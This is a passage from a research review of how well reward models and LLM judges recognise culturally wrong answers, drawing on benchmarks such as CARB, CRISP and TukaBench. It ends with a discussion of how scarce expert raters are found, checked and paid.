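The largest test of whether reward models recognise culturally wrong answers is CARB, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. It has 8,576 prompts, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, and covers ten cultures labelled by language. The Arabic prompts, for example, concern Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

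About 2,000 of the prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, another 2,000 cover idioms, and another 2,000 use collections of toxic language to cover safety. The remaining 2,496 use questions from the World Values Survey.

Guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model, a general language model prompted to judge, averaged 76.5 per cent. Seven of the top ten models were of this kind. The best model trained to produce a score came fifth, with 73.0 per cent. The table shows two models of each kind.

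| Model | Type | English | German | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Prompted judge | 71.5 | 83.4 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 71.5 | 85.3 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Trained to score | 75.9 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Trained to score | 77.5 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

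In English, both models trained to score beat both prompted judges. The judges' lower English scores may come partly from questionable labels. For example, one English prompt is about declining a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. Many English speakers would accept either thanking the colleague and hoping to join another time, which is labeled right, or thanking the colleague and saying "Have fun tonight!", which is one of the replies labeled wrong.

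Safety was the easiest area, with most scores around 80 per cent, and values were the hardest. The values questions may be hard partly because a survey records how opinion divides within a country, but the test accepts only one answer as correct. A reward model could lose marks for favouring a view held by a large minority.

How Zhang and colleagues made the wrong answers probably matters more. For the right answer, they gave a strong language model the prompt and accurate material about the culture. For the wrong ones, they gave models material about a different culture, so a question about China might come with American or Mexican material on the same topic. They then discarded wrong answers that resembled the correct material.

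Most adults who grew up in China could probably spot a Mexican custom in an answer about China, so CARB mostly tests for errors that ordinary members of a culture would notice. The fluent answer to the grandfather question is much harder to catch, because its rule is Islamic and one Sunni school follows it. A reward model that misses a quarter of the errors in CARB will presumably miss a larger share of the errors that only experts see, though CARB doesn't measure that.

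The human checks also fell short of expert review. Three students, trained and assessed by two experts from a translation company, judged samples of the answers using the source texts, with machine translations for unfamiliar languages. They agreed on 81 per cent of the wrong answers but only 72 per cent of the right ones. Some of the reward models' apparent errors may therefore be faults in the test.

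### Content or surface?

A reward model can pick the right answer for a poor reason, such as because the answer contains the word "Chinese". To test for this, Zhang and colleagues took 300 answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and edited each in four ways. One edit changed the cultural content but kept the label, so a claim that Chinese people value the group became a claim that they value the individual. The other three kept the content but removed the word "Chinese", translated the answer into another language, or reworded it.

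Ideally, a reward model's score would change a lot when the content changes and only a little after surface edits. Three of the ten models tested, all among the stronger ones, showed this pattern. The other seven models' scores changed more with the surface edits than with the content.

Some reactions to surface edits are reasonable. Someone who asks a question in Chinese has good reason to dislike an answer in Spanish, and the researchers acknowledge that a missing label can make an answer less clear. The example about Chinese people is a sweeping generalisation, so a model could pass that item by knowing a stereotype. But a model that reacts more to the label than to the content could easily reward a wrong answer that sounds local.

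### Do the scores predict what a trained model does?

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a reward model's CARB score predicts how well it chooses answers. Four language models each wrote 16 answers to every question in three cultural tests, and each of 20 reward models chose one answer from every set of 16. The rank correlation between the reward models' CARB scores and the quality of the answers they chose averaged 0.66 across the 12 combinations of test and language model, compared with 0.27 for M-RewardBench scores.

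These correlations need some caution because the published rankings are inconsistent. For the same cultural test and the same language model, one reward model ranks second in the CARB comparison and twelfth in the M-RewardBench comparison. These ranks are based on how well the reward model's chosen answers do on the test, which shouldn't depend on the benchmark under study.

A second experiment used 17 reward models to train a language model. CARB scores explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the results, and M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10 per cent. The low figure for M-RewardBench depends on one reward model that scored 31 on it, while the others scored between 60 and 92. Without that model, judging by the published numbers, M-RewardBench explains about 35 per cent of the variation on one cultural test and 23 per cent on the other. CARB still predicts the results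 better, so a test of cultural content seems worth having, but its advantage is smaller than the original figures suggest.

### Training a reward model to reason about culture

Zhang and colleagues also propose a training method called Think-as-Locals. The reward model reads a prompt and two answers, writes criteria that suit the culture, and then gives its verdict. Training rewards it in two ways. It gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. It also earns a reward for useful criteria, based on how much they increase the probability it gives to the correct verdict:

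$$\log p(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt, answers, criteria}) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt, answers})$$

The second term rewards the model for writing criteria that lead towards the right answer, not for criteria that merely sound thoughtful. Nobody has to grade the criteria, but someone still has to supply the correct verdict.

On CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, the method raised a small Qwen model's score from 62.6 to 78.8 per cent. A larger version scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 76.0 for the much bigger Qwen3-235B. After this training, the models also responded more to cultural content and less to surface features.

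Most of the improvement may come from the training data. When the researchers retrained RM-R1, a rival reward model of the same size, on their data, its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5, about three points below the new method's score. The data included cultural preferences and examples the researchers had prepared themselves. This suggests that, for a developer, getting correct labels for cultural questions matters more than the training method.

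### When politeness hides the mistake

CARB's questions usually make it obvious that culture matters, but real users often describe a situation without mentioning any custom. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on such situations. In one, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell present. The local norm is to open it in front of the givers. General reward models preferred an answer that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private, which is polite but goes against the norm.

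The researchers had language models write several answers to each situation and let a reward model choose one. They did this on NormCompass, their own test of 222 situations, and on CultureForest, which some of them had built earlier. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answers, from 1 to 5 on NormCompass and as a percentage on CultureForest.

| Who chose the answer | NormCompass, 16 answers | CultureForest, 8 answers | CultureForest, 16 answers |
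|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
| Skywork V2 (4 billion parameters) | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 (27 billion) | 3.80 | 56.68 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (70 billion) | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |
| CRISP (4 billion) | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did slightly worse than random choice, and all seven did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from eight. A model whose scores were unrelated to the norms would do about as well as random choice with either number. These models seem to give higher scores to answers with some feature that goes along with slightly lower quality, and a larger set is more likely to include such an answer. The differences are small, however, and the general models beat random choice on NormCompass.

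Training a language model with a general reward model had much larger effects. A Qwen3 model's CultureForest score fell from 56 to 24 after training with Skywork V2, but was 58 after training with CRISP. Some of the fall may be unrelated to culture, since Yuan and colleagues trace a smaller drop in one of their own models mainly to badly formatted output. The model trained with Skywork V2 also improved from 73 to 77 on a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, so it evidently hadn't forgotten the facts.

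CRISP was trained on preferences from a GPT model instead of human raters. The GPT model scored each training answer given a written statement of the relevant norm, and the researchers turned those scores into preference pairs. The cultural knowledge came from the written norms, which someone had to collect and get right. People who checked a sample of the scores agreed with the GPT model about as well as they agreed with each other. But the same kind of model graded the NormCompass results, so CRISP's lead there may partly come from learning to favor answers that this kind of model scores highly.

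### Why do reward models make these mistakes?

A reward model may miss culturally wrong answers because its raters couldn't see the errors. Its underlying language model may also know too little about the culture or the language. A third possibility is that the preference data contains few cultural questions, or few pairs of answers that differ on a cultural point, in which case the reward model would learn little about the culture even from perfect raters.

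A low CARB score doesn't prove that general raters judged poorly, because outsiders seldom know who rated the answers in a reward model's training data. Mire and colleagues point out that most preference datasets come with little information about their raters. Some, such as the popular public dataset UltraFeedback, used an AI system instead of people to compare answers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that better raters would help. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with older automatic measures of writing quality, reports that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases and that only the best human labels can improve them further. If this also holds for cultural questions, hiring more general raters would be a waste of money. But a reward model that outperforms the raters it learned from would have picked up something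 most of them missed, which would weaken the simple arithmetic above.

The shortage of cultural questions is easier to measure. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by whether they involved culture. A sample counted if it concerned cultural facts, customs, preferences or biases, or simply mentioned something like a local food or holiday.

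| Dataset | Use | Samples labelled | Share involving culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | First training on web text | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Learning to follow instructions | 1,510,000 | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Learning to reason | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Preference training, written by paid participants from many countries | 8,010 | 50% |

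Much of the drop after the first stage comes from a shift towards mathematics, code and science. Mathematics alone makes up 42 per cent of the Dolci samples. But the share involving culture also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, 88 per cent of the web texts involved culture, compared with 49 per cent of the Dolci prompts and 36 per cent of the UltraFeedback prompts. Adding more languages brought in more countries but did not raise the overall share involving culture.

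The exact percentages are uncertain because people who checked the culture labels often disagreed, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language. The web sample also took 10,000 texts from almost every language regardless of its size, so its mix differs from what a typical model is trained on. For the later stages, Sahu and colleagues labelled only the prompts, so a cultural prompt could still come with poor answers.

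Even so, the figures show that better raters alone would have a limited effect. UltraFeedback has about 11,000 cultural prompts for the whole world, and probably few, if any, are about the inheritance rights of grandfathers. If experts rated every pair, the reward model would still have seen hardly any examples of the mistake.

The same problem can arise when raters compare answers that are too similar, as the Community Alignment survey suggested. CARB and CRISP avoid this by deliberately collecting answers that differ in cultural quality, but ordinary preference data may not include such differences.

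Weak coverage of a language contributes, as M-RewardBench shows, but it can't be the whole explanation. Even in English, the language with the best coverage, the top score among CARB's ten leading models was only 77.5 per cent.

The knowledge in the underlying model also matters. On CARB, larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones without any special training. However, when versions of CRISP and Skywork V2 built on the same small Qwen3 model chose among eight answers on CultureForest, CRISP scored 3.5 points higher. That difference must come mostly from training. But CRISP's training used different prompts, answers and source of judgments, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

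### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have changed only the raters' expertise and compared the resulting reward models. The closest is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Then they trained separate language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

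The choice of raters made a modest difference. On measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, models trained on ratings from liberal participants did 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on ratings from conservative participants. The difference was 4.7 points in favour of ratings from White participants over those from Black participants, and 3.4 points in favour of ratings from women over those from men. Keeping every rating, instead of using the majority's, made the reduction in toxicity about 53 per cent larger.

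The groups differed in background and not in tested knowledge, so the experiment can't show what experts would add. Ali and colleagues also trained the language models directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. Each answer had only about three raters, so the groups can't all have rated the same answers. Some of the difference between the trained models may come from which answers each group rated.

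A decisive experiment would keep the prompts, answers, underlying model and training method fixed. Suppose researchers prepared 3,000 pairs of answers about inheritance law. In a third of them, the better-written answer would contain an error that only an expert would see. In another third, the worse-written answer would contain it, so that good writing was not always a warning sign. The rest would be ordinary pairs. Four groups would then rate every pair:

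- general raters from anywhere
- ordinary members of the community, without legal training
- experts in inheritance law
- general raters who have read an expert's short note on each pair

The researchers would train a reward model on each group's choices, repeating the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. They would test all the models on new questions labelled by other experts. The scoring would need to avoid penalizing a model for preferring another valid view on questions where the schools of law disagree.

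Comparing the first two groups would show what belonging to the community adds, and comparing the second and third would show what study adds. The fourth group would help to show why general raters prefer culturally wrong answers. If the notes made its reward model perform as well as the experts', general raters had been missing the errors. If not, they had probably seen the errors and still preferred the better-written answer.

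Because every group would rate the same pairs, the researchers could also mix the labels afterwards, training reward models on data with 5, 10, 20 or 40 per cent expert labels to find the share at which the models start to score correct answers higher. If that share were well below the one predicted by the arithmetic, the reward model would be learning to favour accuracy from the few expert labels or from easier questions. If a model trained entirely on expert labels still did badly, changing the raters would not be enough, and the developer would have to look at the underlying model or collect more examples.

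The main demand would be on the experts' time. At three minutes a pair, rating 3,000 pairs once would take 150 hours, not counting the time to write the notes and label the test questions. A first attempt using translation would take less time, because crowd workers and professional translators in the WMT study have already scored the same translations on the same scale. Researchers with access to the individual scores could train one reward model on each group's ratings, using one rating per passage from each group, and test both models against the professionals' detailed error marks on passages held back from training. The models would differ only in who rated their training data, though the result would be about translation rather than culture.

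## Can a language model replace the missing rater?

An LLM judge could rate those 3,000 pairs of inheritance answers in an afternoon, and no scholar would have to spend 150 hours on them. It costs little and accepts text in almost any language, so developers have the strongest reason to use one where experts are scarce. But a judge is also hardest to check there, because checking it means comparing its verdicts with those of the experts the developers couldn't find.

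Researchers often don't check a language model judge, or they check it in the wrong languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers from the main archive of language technology research. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human labels or reference answers in at least one language. Eight papers report no check of the judge, and three of those used it on languages with little digital text, such as Nepali and Yoruba. Some checks covered only a language that already had human ratings. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge of conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

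The survey covers only papers whose titles or abstracts mention both LLM judges and multilingual or low-resource work, so it probably misses some careful studies. It also describes a study in which Hada and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people in nine languages. When people disagreed about an answer, GPT-4 tended to give the higher score, especially in languages with less text or a non-Latin script. A lenient judge is a particular problem for training because it rewards answers that a careful reader would have marked down.

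### Sixty raters in twelve countries

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested judges on questions where countries might reasonably differ. It used 11 questions about how to interpret six worrying AI behaviours, including political bias, implicit stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. One was whether helping someone with a practical task endorses the belief behind it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote short scenes that raised each question in a local setting. One scene, set in the Philippines, involves *usog*, a folk belief that contact with a stranger can make a child ill. The AI rejects the belief and names medical causes, but agrees to help log a visit and the symptoms for a doctor. Raters had to decide whether the AI was encouraging a delusion, partly encouraging it, or not encouraging it. Each option came with a reason Claude had written.

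Sixty raters, five from each country, labeled 31 scenes each, for a total of 1,860 labels. When Ayad and colleagues took the majority label in each country, only one of the 11 questions had the same answer everywhere. They report that four received opposite answers, but according to one of their captions, eight questions received all three labels, which would make the number at least eight. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the rest about scenes that invoked a stereotype.

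Some of these differences may come from the scenes rather than the raters, because each country's raters saw a different set. If Pakistani raters say "yes" and German raters say "no", the Pakistani scene may have contained a cruder stereotype. Separating the two explanations would require at least some scenes that everyone rated.

Four language models labelled the same scenes. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a weighted kappa of 0.633 with the majority labels. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that treats "yes" against "no" as a worse disagreement than "yes" against "partly". Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and was much cheaper, so the researchers chose it for their later experiments. It gave the same label as the majority 67.7 per cent of the time.

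People from the same country agreed with one another much less than this. Their weighted kappa was 0.28 overall, and ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. The judges' figure compares one model with the majority of five raters, while the raters' figure compares single people, who are each more erratic than a majority. The gap therefore doesn't show that the judges understood each country better than its own people did.

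A simplified case gives a fairer comparison. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and each rater gives the community's usual answer 76.5 per cent of the time. Two such raters would have a kappa of 0.28. Another rater compared with the majority of five others would score about 0.44, and a judge that always gave the community's usual answer would score about 0.82 against that majority. By this rough estimate, the best judge predicted the majority better than a typical lay rater would have, but still scored well below what was possible.

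The judges came closest to the majority in countries such as Nigeria, where the raters also agreed most among themselves. Ayad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the judges' apparent errors reflect real disagreement within countries. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because if five people split three to two, another five might well split the other way, and no judge could match both majorities.

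More worrying, the judges' labels varied less between countries than people's did. A judge that applies the same moderate standard to every country can score well on average and still be wrong where countries differ, which is where a developer needs a local rater.

The experiment provides little evidence about cultural expertise. The raters were lay people selected by a crowdsourcing platform for their national or ethnic affiliation, and every scene was in English, even those for Egypt and France. The ready-made reasons may also have steered people and models towards the same label. A Claude model wrote the scenes, and another Claude model scored highest at judging them, though Gemini's similar score suggests this overlap mattered little.

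Ayad and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash score the behaviour of 13 models from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 for political bias when the scenario mentioned no country, and 2.7 across the 12 countries. The human check covered three labels, not the ten-point scores, so it is hard to tell how much of that six-point gap comes from the model's behaviour and how much from the judge's standards.

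### Languages with less text

Model judges also make mistakes in tasks any fluent speaker could do. In *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers labelled each of 1,500 answers to harmful requests in six African languages as complying, refusing, or missing the point of the request. Telling a refusal from an answer takes no special training, and the researchers left out answers that all three speakers labelled differently. The table shows how often each judge matched the majority label.

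| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 57.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3% | 75.7% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.7% | 62.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.0% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 60.1% | 68.2% |

GPT-4.1 did best in Swahili, which has the most digital text of the six languages. It did worst in Amharic, although Amharic has about as much text as Hausa. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is Amharic's Ge'ez script, which language models break into many more pieces than Latin script.

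The newer models in the table, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored on average only three to four percentage points higher than GPT-4.1. They improved most in Yoruba and Igbo, where Claude Opus 5 gained more than eight points, but both did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. With about 250 answers per language, some of these changes could be chance. Nearly a third of the newer models' labels still differed from the speakers' majority, on a task far easier than checking a point of religious law. Stronger models have come out since, and a team would have to test them the same way to know whether they do better.

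An LLM judge can be useful for rating one quality of a text and useless for another. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared native speakers' and LLM judges' scores for texts that small language models had written in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation between the scores was between 0.33 and 0.46 for grammar and coherence, but only 0.16 for the correctness of the language, which could easily be chance.

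Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that judges reproduce native speakers' ratings of grammar and coherence. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.46 means one set of scores accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The failure on correctness matters more, because the models being judged often strayed from Bashkir. In a separate measurement, only about 60 per cent of the three larger models' output was in Bashkir. A developer who relied on the judges could have picked a model that native speakers find barely acceptable.

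### The same answer in 25 languages

A developer can check a model judge's consistency without native speakers by translating an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes, since the same answer should get the same verdict in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models this way in 25 languages. They used existing collections of parallel texts for five tasks, including questions about a passage, school mathematics and summaries. The judges saw only the correct answers supplied with these collections, so a perfect judge would have approved all of them.

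Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. They put the average at about 0.3, although their published figures average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was worst in languages with little text. Llama 3.3's verdicts on mathematics answers in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English hardly more than expected by chance. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specially for many languages.

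The low kappas make the judges look worse than they were. When nearly every verdict is "correct", two languages will agree most of the time by chance, and kappa gives little credit for the rest. GPT-3.5 approved 97.67 per cent of the answers about passages, so chance agreement was $0.9767^2 + 0.0233^2$, or about 0.954. Its kappa was 0.14. Solving the formula for the agreement that actually occurred gives

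$$p_o = p_e + \kappa(1 - p_e) = 0.954 + 0.14 \times 0.046 \approx 0.96$$

So the verdicts in any two languages matched about 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's kappa for summaries, 0.54, was the highest in the experiment, but it approved only 66 per cent of the correct answers, and by the same calculation its verdicts matched about 79 per cent of the time. A developer would learn more from the share of correct answers a judge approves in each language than from the kappa.

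All the answers in the experiment were correct, so it also can't show how often a judge approves a wrong one, which is the mistake general raters make with the grandfather question. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports similar kappas, from 0.20 to 0.55, on six other collections, and adds that a judge may be consistent and still systematically wrong. For example, a judge that had learned only the Hanafi rule could give the grandfather the whole estate in all 25 languages.

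Fu and Liu suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. With three open models and yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was clearly more consistent than the worst model on four of the five tasks, but it beat the best model on only two. Voting is therefore a reasonable precaution for a developer who can't tell which judge is good, though it can't supply knowledge that most of the judges lack.

### Where judges did well

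Language models come closest to human raters when they are given the right answer first. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) collected rulings of the four Sunni schools on subjects such as prayer, fasting and marriage. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the ruling, and people checked a sample of 96 answers. In English, GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha), while two people reached 0.82 with each other. In Arabic, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. GPT-4o needed little knowledge of Islamic law because it was asked how close two answers were in meaning. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached 0.73 in English but 0.46 in Arabic, so even this easier task depends on how well the judge knows the language.

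Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, also gave their judge a reference answer. In one case the reference answer had the time for the dawn prayer beginning at true dawn, and the judge rejected an answer that confused dawn with sunrise. On 200 answers in Arabic and English, the judge agreed with human raters 79 per cent of the time. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about six points. The human raters' kappa with each other was only 0.51, so some of the judge's disagreements with them were probably over answers that people also found hard to rate.

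The test leaves out the hardest kind of question, because Bhatia and colleagues kept only questions with a single answer that the texts support. The grandfather question would not qualify. A judge given one reference answer to it would mark other schools' correct rulings as wrong, as the *MAWARITH* scoring does.

Bhatia and colleagues also used a judge in place of raters during training. A large Qwen model scored answers for accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness on training examples that came with reference answers. The researchers used these scores to train three smaller models, whose accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the previous training stage. The gains are small, and an LLM judge measured them too, but they show that a judge with reference answers can provide a usable training signal.

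Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own cultural knowledge. *ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a roughly equal mix of correct texts and texts with a cultural error. A model trained for the study to find such errors was right 79.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 scored more than ten points lower. Guessing would score about 50. Many of the errors were wrong options from quizzes. A language model inserted the others, such as a claim that no Germans like schnitzel, which most Germans would recognise as false. An answer that states one school's rule correctly but omits the other schools' rules would presumably be harder to fault.

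Language-model judges are also better at ranking whole models than at rating single answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* describes work by Watts and colleagues on South Asian languages, in which GPT-4 and people agreed with an average kappa of 0.49 when choosing between two answers and 0.31 when scoring one at a time. Agreement was lower for answers with culturally specific content. Yet the paired choices of GPT-4 and people produced quite similar model rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

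Averaging over hundreds of answers explains much of the difference, because a judge's random mistakes largely cancel out in a leaderboard score. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for fluent answers, which would bias a reward model just as the same preference in general raters does.

### Simulating a whole community

Some questions have no expert answer because they are about what a community thinks. For these, a developer might ask language models to answer as if they were Peruvians or Greeks, and treat the replies as a survey. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared such replies with real responses to the World Values Survey in ten countries. For each country, they gave ten models six versions of a prompt, which produced 60 simulated respondents.

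They analysed both groups with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that uses the pattern of agreement within a group to infer its shared answers and how well each member knows them. They could then compare the models with people on both their shared answers and how unanimous they were. The table gives the share of questions on which the models' shared answer matched people's, for six of the 12 subjects. One column covers five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and the other covers five with more, such as Peru and the United States.

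| Subject | Match, more diverse countries | Match, less diverse countries | More unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | Models, in both groups |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | Models, in both groups |
| Security | 77% | 37% | Models in diverse countries, people in the others |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | People, in both groups |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | Models, in both groups |
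| Economic values | 28% | 32% | Models, in both groups |

Religious values and corruption were the only subjects on which the models matched people at least 80 per cent of the time in both groups of countries. Across all 12 subjects, they matched about half the time on average. That figure slightly understates how close the models came, because an answer near people's on the scale counted as a mismatch, just as a distant one did.

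The models' answers were more unanimous than people's on ten of the 12 subjects in the more diverse countries and on eight in the other countries. On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the majority's answer but exaggerated how many people share it. They did worse on economic values and science, where their answers agreed closely with one another but mostly weren't the community's. A developer who saw such close agreement might think the question was settled and train a model to ignore a large minority.

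Some of this unanimity comes from how Pothugunta and Lalor built their sample. Each model answered six times with the randomness in its word choice turned off, and five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family. Sixty replies from so few models, half of them related, are bound to resemble one another more than replies from 60 strangers would. But a developer who simulates raters would probably build a similar sample, because the choice of different models is limited.

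Adding simulated raters to a real panel is also risky because any method that treats agreement as a sign of knowledge may rate the models highly for agreeing with one another. When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed models and people together, some models scored above the average person on several subjects. They point out that this means the models were closer to the majority pattern, not that they knew the culture better.

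### The least a team should check

A team needs to test a judge in the language, community and subject where it will work before trusting it. The survey of judges in low-resource languages recommends having humans rate at least a small subset, estimating statistical uncertainty, and recording the raters' language skills and expertise. It treats command of a language and of a culture as separate things to test.

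Two cultural experts could do a minimal version in about two working days between them. The team would first draw 100 answers at random from those the judge will rate. Each expert would also plant an error in each of 25 correct answers, choosing errors that a general reader would miss, such as leaving out another school's rule. Each expert would then label the 100 ordinary answers and the other's 25 altered ones, without seeing the other's labels or the judge's. At three minutes an answer, the labelling would take 12.5 hours in total.

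The team can then measure how often the two experts agree with each other on the ordinary answers, and how often the judge agrees with each expert. Comparing the judge with one expert at a time avoids the problem in the CuBEs figures, where agreement was measured against single raters in some cases and a majority in others. If the experts often disagree, the prompts may be too vague, and the team should fix them before blaming the judge.

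A judge can agree with the expert on most answers and still be useless. If one ordinary answer in ten contains an error that only an expert would notice, a judge that approves everything will agree with the expert 90 per cent of the time. The team should therefore report separately what share of the planted errors the judge caught and what share of the good answers it wrongly rejected. If it caught 35 of the 50 planted errors, its true detection rate probably lies between 57 and 83 per cent, which is precise enough to rule out a very poor judge but not to choose between two decent ones.

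Other checks need no expert time. The team can reorder the answers, reword the judge's instructions and translate the material, then see whether the verdicts change. The survey describes an experiment by Devine in which a judge ranked the same responses five times in shuffled order, and only 8.4 per cent of the top-ranked responses kept the same rank every time. The judge should also come from a different model family than the model that wrote the answers, since language models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

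If a judge fails on planted errors, the team may still be able to use it just for comparing answers with an expert's reference. If the team can't find two experts for even a day each, it has no grounds for trusting the judge on that subject, however well the judge did in English. The team also has to rerun the test for each new judge, since newer rivals to GPT-4.1 did worse than it in Swahili.

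## How are scarce raters found, checked and paid?

A team that can't find two experts may be looking in the wrong place. Each place makes some people easy to reach and others very hard to find. The table shows the usual pattern, though a careful team can add its own checks.

| Where a team looks | Who is easy to reach | Who is often missing | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd platforms with nationality filters | People online who want small paid tasks | Older and rural people, and countries with few users | Account details, approval rate, attention tests |
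| Expert marketplaces | Graduates and licensed professionals | People who learned outside formal education | Degrees, CVs, interviews |
| In-house teams | Specialists who want regular work with one company | Scholars with full-time posts elsewhere | Interviews, tests, quality of work over time |
| Universities and professional bodies | Lecturers, doctors, lawyers and their students | Busy senior people and the self-taught | Job title or qualification |
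| Community organisations | People whom a local group knows | People outside the group's network | Language and local knowledge, vouched for in person |
| Open calls for volunteers | Enthusiasts with free time and an internet connection | People who can't afford unpaid work | Often only what volunteers state about themselves |

### Crowd platforms, marketplaces and in-house teams

Crowd platforms are quick and fairly cheap. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* paid raters $20 an hour, and they took 42 minutes on average to judge 48 conversations, so each rater cost about $14 before any platform fee. But the researchers chose their eight countries because many Prolific users live there, and they still recruited only three people for each. A third of the raters, including all three Americans, were volunteers from the researchers' own university.

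Expert marketplaces are companies that match AI developers with people who hold degrees or professional licences. They suit medicine and law, where a team can often look up a doctor or lawyer in an official register, but no register lists the people who can explain a funeral song. A marketplace might therefore have ten qualified applicants for a question about tax and none for one about burial customs, even in a country where thousands of people could answer it.

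Some developers hire specialists themselves. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its raters and other data workers "AI tutors". In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 of them as it moved from general tutors to specialists. xAI announced that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields including science and engineering, finance, medicine and safety.

xAI reportedly paused some of this specialist hiring in early June 2026. The evidence is weak, because DoNews' *xAI暂停招聘AI导师，Grok专业训练策略调整* (2026) is a short Chinese news item with a notice that an AI model generated it. The item names accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians as the affected fields. It blames an overloaded human resources department and calls the pause temporary. Four days later, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported that xAI was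 looking for Chinese tutors, so any pause was either short or partial.

Comedy may be the only cultural field named, since jokes depend heavily on shared references. The search for Chinese tutors suggests that a company will pay for language skills when it wants to enter a large market. Companies have much less commercial reason to pay for the languages of smaller communities, so a general move towards specialists may do little for those communities.

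### Universities, community groups and volunteers

Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda tried recruiting experts through local researchers. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project found health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda to write questions likely to draw a harmful answer from a language model. The team trained 259 people, and 155 became co-authors of the final 8,091 questions, which suggests that about two in five trainees dropped out or produced nothing usable.

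Rashid and colleagues struggled to recruit experienced professionals, who were too busy, so they turned to younger ones with advanced degrees and at least three years of work. They found that the questions became slightly worse because these recruits had less practical knowledge. They give no figures for the drop, but it is a useful warning that teams short of time will tend to settle for degrees, which are easier to find than experience.

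Professional networks can also leave out whole groups. Rashid and colleagues list pastors and reverend fathers as examples of religious leaders but no imams, although Nigeria, which supplied the most experts, has one of the world's largest Muslim populations. The list is only a sample of job titles, so some imams may have taken part. A team that wanted judgments on Islamic inheritance would need to check whether any did.

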